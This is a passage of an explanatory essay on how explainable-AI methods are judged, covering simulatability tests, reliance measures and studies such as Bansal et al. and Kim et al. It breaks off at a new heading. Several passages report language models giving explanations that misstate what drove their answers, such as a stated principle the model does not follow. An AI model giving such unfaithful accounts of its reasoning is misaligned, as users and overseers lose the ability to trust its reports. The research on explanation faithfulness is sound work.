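# Should users' reliance on AI predictions decide whether an explanation succeeded?

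## Predictions, explanations and the outcomes used to judge them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI models' behaviour understandable to people. It grew quickly in the 2010s, as machine-learning models entered medical diagnosis, credit scoring, hiring and bail decisions, and many were too complicated for anyone to understand by inspection. Researchers in the field either build models simple enough to read or generate explanations to accompany the output of more complicated ones. Both approaches are meant to benefit the people who use the models, but what counts as a benefit is much less settled. This matters because an explanation can do well on one test and badly on another.

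In the basic situation, a model uses the features of a single case to make a prediction, such as a yes-or-no answer, a price or a recommended treatment. A person sees the case and the prediction, with or without an explanation, and decides whether to follow the prediction or override it. Fok and Weld (2023) call this AI-advised decision making in *In Search of Verifiability*. They distinguish it from other uses of explanations, such as debugging or auditing, where an engineer wants to know how a model behaves in general and isn't deciding a particular case.

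Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. The physician has a chest radiograph, a risk score from a computer-vision model and perhaps an explanation of the score. A biopsy that finds disease earns 1 point, a biopsy on a healthy patient earns 0, and not ordering a biopsy earns a fixed amount in between. The physician may also have information from examining the patient that the model lacks. Decision researchers call this the broken-leg problem, after an anecdote about a model that predicts very well whether people will go to the cinema in a given week, but whose prediction should be ignored for someone known to have a broken leg. Such information is one reason to leave the decision to a person.

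### Readable models and added explanations

An interpretable model is one whose own workings people can, in principle, read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed laypeople a model that predicted the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side from two features, number of bathrooms and square footage. The screen displayed each feature's weight, so participants could reproduce any prediction with a little multiplication and addition. The model accounted for 82% of the variation in prices, and a version with eight features was almost exactly as accurate.

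The other approach leaves a complicated model as it is and produces an explanation afterwards. Four forms are common.

- **Feature weights** are numbers for how much each feature pushed the prediction up or down. A model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might come with a bar for age and another for earlier arrests. One widely used method, LIME, gets such numbers by fitting a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour on inputs close to the case in hand.
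- **Highlighted words** do the same job for text. A model labels an online review as deceptive, and the interface colours the words that counted most towards the label.
- **Similar examples** are other cases that resemble this one. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) adapts an income-prediction task in which the AI's advice arrives with the two nearest neighbours of the person in question (although in that experiment multimodal language models stood in for the human users).
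- **Written reasons** are sentences in ordinary language, as when a language model answers a multiple-choice question and adds a short account of why.

Written reasons can look similar but have different origins, so a reader could easily mistake one kind for another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares rationales that a language model generates for itself with sentences that merely put computed feature weights into words.

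An explanation added afterwards can also misdescribe the model, which cannot happen when the screen shows the model's own weights. The two kinds of explanation look similar to the person viewing them, though. Fok and Weld's table of past experiments lists the apartment model's visible weights under feature importance, along with weights that researchers computed afterwards for opaque models.

### Why a criterion is needed

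Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe interpretability as a latent property, which researchers can neither set nor measure directly. A designer can reduce the number of features, show or hide the weights, or rearrange the screen, and a researcher can then record what people do. Any evidence that the design made the model more interpretable has to come from the design's effects on what people do.

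For a long time, much of the field relied on intuition to judge whether a model was interpretable. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the standard amounted to "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then compete to build more accurate models of that class. This gave them no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples, or to find out whether doctors and loan officers need the same thing.

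Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, and researchers still cite them:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation tests the explanation on the people who would use it, doing the real job or a close version of it, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part cheaply. A participant might see an input and an explanation and guess the model's output, or work out what would have to change in the input to change the output.
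- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. Researchers score the explanation on a formal proxy, such as how few features it uses, which is reasonable only if someone has already shown with human participants that the proxy is a good one.

They advised matching the level to the claim, so that a paper that claims to help with a particular application would test its method there. Few papers have tested anything on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7%, reported human testing. The true share is probably higher, because their search could find only papers that mentioned human testing in the title or abstract. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five had evaluated a method with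 users, which is still a minority. Many of the studies that Suh and colleagues read asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable.

The three levels describe how realistic a test is but don't specify what to record during it. Four outcomes are most common, and the apartment experiments include a version of each.

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the model's output. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants guessed what price the model would give an apartment before seeing the model's price. *Reliance* is following a prediction, which the study measured by how close a participant's own final price was to the model's after seeing it. *Error detection* is telling wrong predictions from right ones. The researchers tested this with unusual apartments at the end of the sequence, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square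 feet, for which the model's price was much too high. *Decision performance* is how good the final decisions are by a stated scoring rule, in this case the difference between the participant's price and the apartment's actual sale price.

An explanation that improves one outcome may not improve the others. Someone who can guess every output of a model knows how it behaves but may still have no idea whether its outputs are true. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) accordingly treats successful guessing as a minimal requirement for an explanation, which may not improve the joint performance of person and AI. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) separates the outcomes further, testing each facet of usefulness in its own experiment on the ground that usefulness "is not a single construct".

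### Where the reliance criterion came from

None of the sample experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim list measures reliance. That criterion came from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and predates the current wave of work on explanations. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how operators use automation and named two kinds of error. *Misuse* is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, and they found that frequent false alarms commonly cause it.

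Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), collected cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, a distinction that later work has kept. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a system and have no time to switch it on. They advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do, and they thought designers could achieve this partly by simplifying the system's algorithms or revealing how they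 operate.

Explanations are one way to act on that last recommendation. If people rely on a machine badly because they misjudge it, showing them how it works should correct the misjudgement, and better reliance is the natural test of whether the explanation worked. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) gave an early reason for some doubt. In its experiments, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with the help of an automated aid. Once they had seen the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even where the trust was unwarranted.

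The idea reached AI research on a large scale through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The goal was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019). Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. The agency's managers held that no automatic score was sufficient and that an explanation should be judged by how it helped its users, so the evaluation plan had people perform tasks with explanations, with partial explanations and with none.

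DARPA's list of measures included appropriate trust, user satisfaction, the accuracy of the user's mental model and task performance, with the ability to identify and correct the system's errors as "extra credit". Since then, many researchers have moved from asking users about their trust to observing whether they follow the right predictions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and found that the definitions and metrics were still fragmented.

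### A hundred cases

A small example helps to keep the outcomes apart. Take 100 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer. A person answers all of them alone, and so does an AI model, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Person wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The AI alone scores 80 and the person alone scores 70. Because there are only two possible answers, the person and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They disagree on 30 cases, and whom the person follows matters only in those cases. Someone who always followed whichever was right would score 90, because the person and the AI are both wrong on the remaining 10.

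A person who always follows the AI gets 80 right, and one who tosses a coin at each disagreement gets 75 right on average. To beat the AI working alone, the person has to choose correctly in more than 20 of the 30 disagreements, which is hard for someone who is less accurate than the AI overall.

How often the person follows the AI tells us surprisingly little. Suppose it happens in 20 of the 30 disagreements. If those are the 20 in which the AI is right, the final score is 90. If they are the 10 in which the AI is wrong plus 10 of the others, the score is 70, and the person might as well have worked alone. (The example holds the person's own answers fixed. Real users often see the prediction before they have made up their minds, and it may change how they look at the case.)

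An explanation might persuade the coin-tosser to follow the AI in every disagreement, which would raise the score from 75 to 80 without helping that person recognise a single error. Or it might make the model's workings perfectly clear without changing any decisions. Does changing whom people follow, or failing to, settle whether an explanation succeeded?

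## Simulatability, or whether people can predict the model

An explanation is information about a model, so one natural test is whether people know more about the model after reading it, whatever they then decide. Researchers can test this by measuring simulatability, or how often people's guesses match the model's outputs. The guesser is called the simulator, and researchers now often use a second AI model in that role.

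Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two forms of the test. In *forward simulation*, the simulator sees a new input and guesses the model's output. If the model approves or refuses loans, for example, the simulator reads about a new applicant and guesses the decision. This requires a general picture of the model. In *counterfactual simulation*, the simulator sees an input and the model's output for it, then guesses the output for an altered version of that input. For example, the simulator reads about an applicant whom the model refused and guesses whether it would still refuse if the applicant had never missed a payment. This requires knowing what that particular output depended on.

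The score is a difference:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If people guess 60 outputs out of 100 correctly without explanations and 72 with them, the gain is 12 percentage points. The subtraction matters because people can predict many outputs from common sense alone, such as a loan model refusing an applicant with no income. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which is 40 points in this example, so the normalised gain is 30%.

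### The argument from understanding

The argument for judging explanations by whether they help people predict the model is that understanding a model means being able to say what it would do, and explanations are meant to help people understand the model. A loan officer who can't tell which applicants the model will refuse doesn't understand it, however confident the officer feels. By this reasoning, an explanation that doesn't improve people's predictions hasn't helped them understand the model.

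The test is also practical. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation of them directly. But anyone who can run the model can check what the explanation implies about its outputs.

The first step would fail if someone could predict a model without understanding it, or understand it without being able to predict it. The second step has a more ordinary weakness, in that the test questions may not cover what the explanation conveyed. One of Hase and Bansal's models classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as a positive review. According to one explanation, the word "bittersweet" secured the positive output. Readers then had to predict the output for a version with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed.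 That output was negative. The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so a reader might have learned something true about the first output and still had no way to predict the second.

Better predictions can also be misleading, because people may have learned about films or loans from the explanation without learning anything about the model.

### The experiment that set the method

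Hase and Bansal designed their study with these problems in mind. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test, and the study collected 39 usable tests with 2,166 responses in total. One neural network predicted whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

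In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then guessed its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and guessed again for the same new cases. In the counterfactual test, they guessed the model's outputs for altered inputs, first without and then with an explanation of its output for the original input.

The design had four controls. The researchers gave no explanations for the test cases, since some explanations display the model's output and would reveal the answer (three earlier studies had made this mistake). They compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained, to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of exposure to the model. They made students guess on every input, because a method that covers only a few easy cases would otherwise look better than it is. And they balanced the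 test cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right.

This last control is needed because people can predict many of an accurate model's outputs just by doing the task themselves. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, the AI is right on 80, so someone who knows every correct answer but nothing about the AI would match it on 80. The person in that example, who is right on only 70, matches the AI on 70 cases: the 60 that both get right and the 10 that both get wrong. That person could score 70% on a simulation test without knowing anything about the AI, and an explanation that made people better at the task would raise the score further. Hase and Bansal's networks were right about 81% and 83% of the time, so their tests would have had this problem without the control. When half of the model's outputs are wrong, someone who always gives the true answer scores 50%, the same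 as guessing at random.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for a model that identifies birds, counts a guess as a successful simulation if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. A participant can therefore succeed by predicting the model's mistake without knowing what the bird is. The study records separately whether the participant named the bird correctly.

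Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods. LIME gives feature weights. Anchor gives a rule under which the model's output nearly always stays the same. Prototype shows a known case that the model treats as similar. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that flips the output. Composite combines all four.

LIME raised students' accuracy at predicting the income model by 11 points, from a baseline of about 71%, but raised it by only 1 point on film reviews. Prototype explanations raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points, from a baseline of 63%, but had no clear effect on forward ones. No other method clearly raised accuracy on either dataset or either kind of test, including Composite, which gave students the most information.

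The margins of error were around nine points either way, so several of the other methods may also have helped by a useful amount. The study also included twenty of these comparisons, and about one would probably look significant by chance. Its results are therefore more useful for deciding how to run the test than for choosing a method.

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings. But the ratings were little help in predicting who would guess correctly. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. If ratings and gains in accuracy really are unrelated, asking users whether an explanation helped them understand is a poor substitute for testing them.

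### Language models that explain themselves

A language model's written explanation of one answer often implies answers to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) bases a test on this. If a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

For each explanation, the researchers had language models write related questions and kept those whose answers the explanation implied. They then compared each implied answer with the model's actual answer. *Precision* is the share of these questions on which the two answers match. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions, so an explanation that implies answers to varied questions scores higher than one that implies answers only to variations of one question. Precision and generality were uncorrelated.

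On yes-or-no factual questions, where human annotators worked out the implied answers, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a BLT would be hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no.

Annotators also rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01 to 0.02), even though annotators agreed moderately well on them. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

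Their precision figures are seriously limited because the study had no condition without explanations. We can't compare a precision of 80% with how well people would have guessed from the original answer alone. The main studies of 2026 restored this comparison.

### What people gain, and what AI judges gain

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 people a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to guess GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. Participants guessed first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct guesses in 700 that could well be chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

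The participants' written reasons help explain this. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up. They added little when people were already guessing correctly, or when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail drew people away from a correct guess. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

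When Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to AI judges, the gains were far larger, about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same guess as the human only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but those annotators had a narrower job, deciding what an explanation logically implied. An AI judge may do that job fairly well and still be a poor substitute for an ordinary user.

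The largest positive result, from Mayne and colleagues, also concerns AI simulators. They asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for yes-or-no judgements on cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's judgement on a similar real case that differed in at most two features. Explanations made these predictions more accurate for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

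Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five guessers to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

These gains are evidence that explanations can carry information about a model, but some of the information is about the task. To measure how much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly, for example from 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 family. So most of the benefit didn't depend on special knowledge of the model being explained, though a model's own explanations did add a little.

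*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same two researchers as the study with 28 participants, found a similar pattern in a reading task. Three small language models answered questions about a passage, and an AI judge guessed their answers to another question about the same passage. The gains depended heavily on the form of the explanation:

| Explanation shown to the judge | Gain in exactly matching answers, in points |
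|---|---|
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The influential evidence, reworded fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Reasons given after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning did best by a wide margin. But when the judge used one model's reasoning to guess the other two models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for the model that had produced the reasoning. Much of what the judge learned was therefore about the passage rather than the model.

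### Shortcuts open to AI simulators

An AI simulator that can already do the task may hardly need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, which sorted items such as film reviews and short biographies. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases. Even without explanations or examples of the classifiers' behaviour, the simulators scored above 70% on several datasets.

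Because the cases were balanced between the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, so the simulators were apparently making many of the same mistakes. A simulator can therefore still score well on balanced cases if it tends to be wrong where the model is. People may have the same advantage if a sarcastic review fools both them and the classifier. Adding explanations changed relatively few guesses.

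Researchers can hide the category names so that the simulator has to guess "Class 0" or "Class 1" and can't simply classify the text, but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote an empty explanation that revealed only which category each label stood for, and it beat every genuine method of the same type. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, testing more of the model's errors, and using tasks that the simulator can't easily do by itself. Their simulators were fairly small (at most 15 billion parameters), and larger ones may make better use of explanations.

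The simulator's capability can even determine whether an explanation appears to help or harm. Karvonen and colleagues collected surprising behaviours from real conversations and found their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. An explanation that attributes the error to the parameter names should let a reader predict that renaming them would make it less frequent.

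The researchers trained two models to explain their own behaviour in this way, and gave the explanations to five simulators of increasing ability. The models' explanations did not help before training, but afterwards they helped the weakest simulators and hurt the strongest. The strong simulators could already guess well from the conversation alone, and the trained models' explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

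A simulatability gain depends on both the explanation and what the reader could already work out without it. Results from weak AI simulators are therefore poor evidence of how much doctors would gain, and results from students may be poor evidence for engineers.

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of reader, as Hase and Potts (2026) found in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They made simulatability a training target by rewarding language models for reasoning that let a second model guess their answers to altered questions. Some alterations removed a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Training raised the second model's score for detecting the cue's influence by 35 points, while accuracy on more general related questions rose by 2 points.

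### Someone who has memorised the model

Suppose a clerk has seen so many of a loan model's decisions over ten years that he can guess the next one almost every time. He knows that it refuses people from three postcodes, but not that it gives each postcode a score based on how many past borrowers there failed to repay. It seems wrong to say that he understands the model, even though he can predict it.

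A defender of simulatability can reply that a better test would find the limits of the clerk's ability. If repayment in one of the postcodes improved and someone updated the scores, the clerk would start guessing wrongly. This is a good reply wherever experience leaves gaps, and it is a reason to ask counterfactual questions about unfamiliar cases.

The reply fails if someone memorises all of the model's outputs. A model with ten yes-or-no features has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a determined person could learn the output for each and get full marks on any forward or counterfactual test. Yet two programs can give the same output for every input while working differently, one by adding up points and the other by going through a list of rules, and the memoriser couldn't tell which one the model used. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) quotes an assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified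 in 2020, that two models make the same predictions "if and only if they use the same reasoning process". The example shows that this is false, at least for small programs.

How much the case matters depends on what the explanation was for. The memoriser could compare rows of the table and work out that an applicant would have got the loan with no missed payments, which may be all the applicant wants to know. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" in this sense, to mean a claim about behaviour that experiments can test. An engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know how it reaches its outputs, which the table doesn't show.

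The memoriser is also a counterexample to the second step of the argument. If this person is shown the list of rules, the simulatability gain will be zero because their guesses were already perfect, even though they have learned how the model works.

Something like the clerk's position arises in practice. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small language models on about 24,000 examples of prompt edits, each labelled yes or no for whether the edit had changed a model's behaviour, with no explanation. Each model learned to predict how edits would affect the other about as well as the other could predict the effects on itself. Both approached or matched the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model. Examples alone taught them a good deal about what another model would do.

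### A chess engine

An explanation of a chess engine's move can succeed without making the engine much easier to predict. Suppose an engine much stronger than any human gives up a knight, and a commentator shows a club player why. If Black takes the knight, a file opens and White gets a winning attack on the king. The player follows each step and checks the main variations on a board, but will still be little better at guessing the engine's moves in the next game.

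No explanation of ordinary length could make a club player much better at predicting the engine's moves. Anyone who could reliably guess those moves could play as well as the engine by playing them, so full simulatability would require an explanation that turns a club player into the strongest player in the world. More information about the engine wouldn't help either. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly but are almost useless to a person trying to predict it, and the same is true of the engine's code.

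Perhaps the next game is an unfair test, and the questions should stay close to the position that the commentator explained. A player who understood the commentary should be able to say that the engine wouldn't give up the knight if a black pawn blocked the open file. Mayne and colleagues keep their altered cases close to the originals for a related reason. They warn against questions that depend on knowledge the explanation doesn't supply, and take an example from Chen and colleagues. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains the answer by comparing their weights. To predict whether it would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader also has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

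Questions about slightly altered positions preserve part of the idea, because they can show that the player understood the commentary. But moving a single pawn may create a better move on the other side of the board, which a club player has no hope of seeing. The researcher would have to choose changes in which only the explained factor matters. A good score would then show that the player understood the commentary on this move, but it would provide little evidence about whether the player could predict the engine.

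The commentary may have helped the player in another way. After checking the variations, the player has good reason to think the knight sacrifice works, and can decide whether to play it even if they can't guess what the engine would play on the following move.

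## Reliance, and whether people follow the right predictions

A club player who copies the engine's knight sacrifice is relying on the engine, whether or not they could have predicted the move. Reliance matters to anyone who worries that people will follow bad recommendations or ignore good ones. It's also easy to study, because a researcher can check whether the person's final answer matches the AI's. But a match may be weak evidence of reliance if the person would have given that answer anyway, and it's a bad outcome if the AI was wrong. Researchers have devised several measures of reliance, which differ in whether they account for these two problems.

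### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Lee and See distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. For example, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy."

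They also point out that people can rely on advice without trusting its source. You might distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is your best option.

The evidence on how closely stated trust and reliance go together is mixed. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied people who used an AI system for fact-checking. Overall, those who said they trusted the system more also agreed with it more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), so stated trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. The reported correlation was negative within each of the study's three groups, which saw different explanations or none. Both results could hold if the groups that trusted the AI more also followed it much more, but then the overall correlation is a poor guide to what any individual will do.

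In the interviews of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said that AI systems hallucinate, reason shallowly and are weak at mathematics, yet they relied heavily on these systems. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. By contrast, *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) found that participants' stated trust broadly matched how often they followed the AI's advice. Asking about trust is therefore worthwhile, but researchers have to look at people's decisions to know whether an explanation changed them.

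### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. In the example of a hundred cases, the person and the AI agree on 70 before the person sees the AI's predictions. The person would therefore have an agreement rate of 70% even if they ignored the AI.

The *switching rate* avoids this by recording what people answered first. It is the share of cases in which they change their answer after seeing the AI's, and it is most informative when researchers count only the cases where the first answer differed from the AI's. If the person in the example switches to the AI's answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements, the switching rate is 67% and the agreement rate is 90%. The reason to leave out the other 70 cases, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, is that when a person's first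 answer already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

To measure switching, researchers must ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's prediction. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments did this. The drawback, which Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who have already worked through a case and committed to an answer may be less willing to accept the AI's than people who see the case and the prediction together.

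When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way. *Weight of advice* measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose someone first values an apartment at $800,000, sees that the AI's estimate is $1,000,000, and settles on $850,000. The person has closed $50,000 of the $200,000 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.25. Ignoring the AI gives 0 and adopting its estimate gives 1. The measure is undefined if the person's first estimate equals the AI's, and it can mislead if the two are close. A person who starts at $990,000 and moves to $995,000 gets 0.5 for a trivial change.

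None of these measures accounts for whether the AI was right. If the apartment sold for $780,000, moving the estimate to $850,000 made it less accurate.

For many years this omission didn't bother researchers much, because they wanted to know how to get people to accept advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this goal suited situations in which the adviser and the client wanted different things, such as when a financial adviser's bonus depended on which products clients bought. It doesn't suit medical diagnosis, where a physician who would have correctly diagnosed a cancer without help might accept an AI's mistaken all-clear, relying on the AI more and leaving the patient worse off. If more reliance were success in itself, the best explanation would be one that persuaded people to accept every prediction, and a designer could do equally well by preventing users from overriding the AI.

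### Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong answers

By 2020 several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its predictions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is more accurate, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their scores, so the improvement is not evidence that explanations help people decide when to follow it.

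They therefore chose test cases on which people and the AI would be about equally accurate. Two of their tasks were to judge whether a beer review or a book review was positive or negative. Participants judged 50 reviews, and the AI was right on 84% of them. In the third task they answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions of the kind used for admission to American law schools, and the AI was right on 65%. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers in total and assigned them to different kinds of help:

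- no AI;
- the AI's prediction, with a figure for its confidence;
- the prediction, the confidence and an explanation of the predicted answer;
- the same, with an explanation of the AI's second choice as well;
- an *adaptive* version, which explained only the predicted answer when the AI was confident and explained the top two when it wasn't.

For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words chosen by LIME. Another group saw an adaptive version with phrases that one of the researchers picked by hand. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers wrote short arguments with the help of a preparation book. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't do by simply copying the AI.

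On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the predicted answer. On every task, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no form of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing just the prediction and confidence.

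Explaining the predicted answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations had made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

This was true of beer reviews and logic questions but not of book reviews, where explaining the predicted answer improved accuracy by 5% over showing the confidence figure when the AI was wrong. The researchers guess that most people found the AI's mistakes on books obvious and learned to discount the AI. Participants got feedback after every answer, and 30% of those who judged books said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered logic questions.

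As the researchers had hoped, adaptive explanations led people to agree with the AI less often when it was uncertain, but people's final accuracy was no better. They still had to notice the AI's confident mistakes, and when they rejected its answer to a four-option question, they had to work out which of the other three was right. Hand-picked explanations didn't significantly improve decisions on beer reviews either, although 53% of participants rated them useful, compared with 38% for the automatic ones.

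The experiment compared explanations against a confidence figure, which already helps people judge when the AI might be wrong, so its result shows only what highlighted words and short arguments add to that figure. The result also doesn't show how much of the loss came from people following the AI too often and how much from failing to tell its right predictions from its wrong ones, a distinction central to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024).

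Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how these reasons affect reliance. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers attributed to a fictional assistant called Theta. They had prepared the answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of the answers were wrong, though participants weren't told how many. An answer could come with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The explanations gave reasons for thinking the answer was correct and didn't necessarily describe how a model had reached it.

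The figures below are agreement rates:

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theta right** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Theta wrong** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. They also made people more confident, whether the answer was right or wrong, and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources did better, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10, even though people who had sources but no explanation opened a link only about 28% of the time.

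In the first column, people who saw only an answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. This is probably because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Many participants probably believed the wrong answer already and would have given it without Theta. The researchers didn't ask participants for their own answers before showing them Theta's, so we can't separate these people from those Theta misled. Comparing the columns is safer, since the researchers assigned questions to the formats at random.

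Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted these wrong answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or with none. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, and only three questions were affected, so something else about those questions might explain the result. But it is some evidence that people read explanations and react to flaws they can see, though a false explanation that was consistent would not alert them in this way.

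### Grading reliance by the outcome

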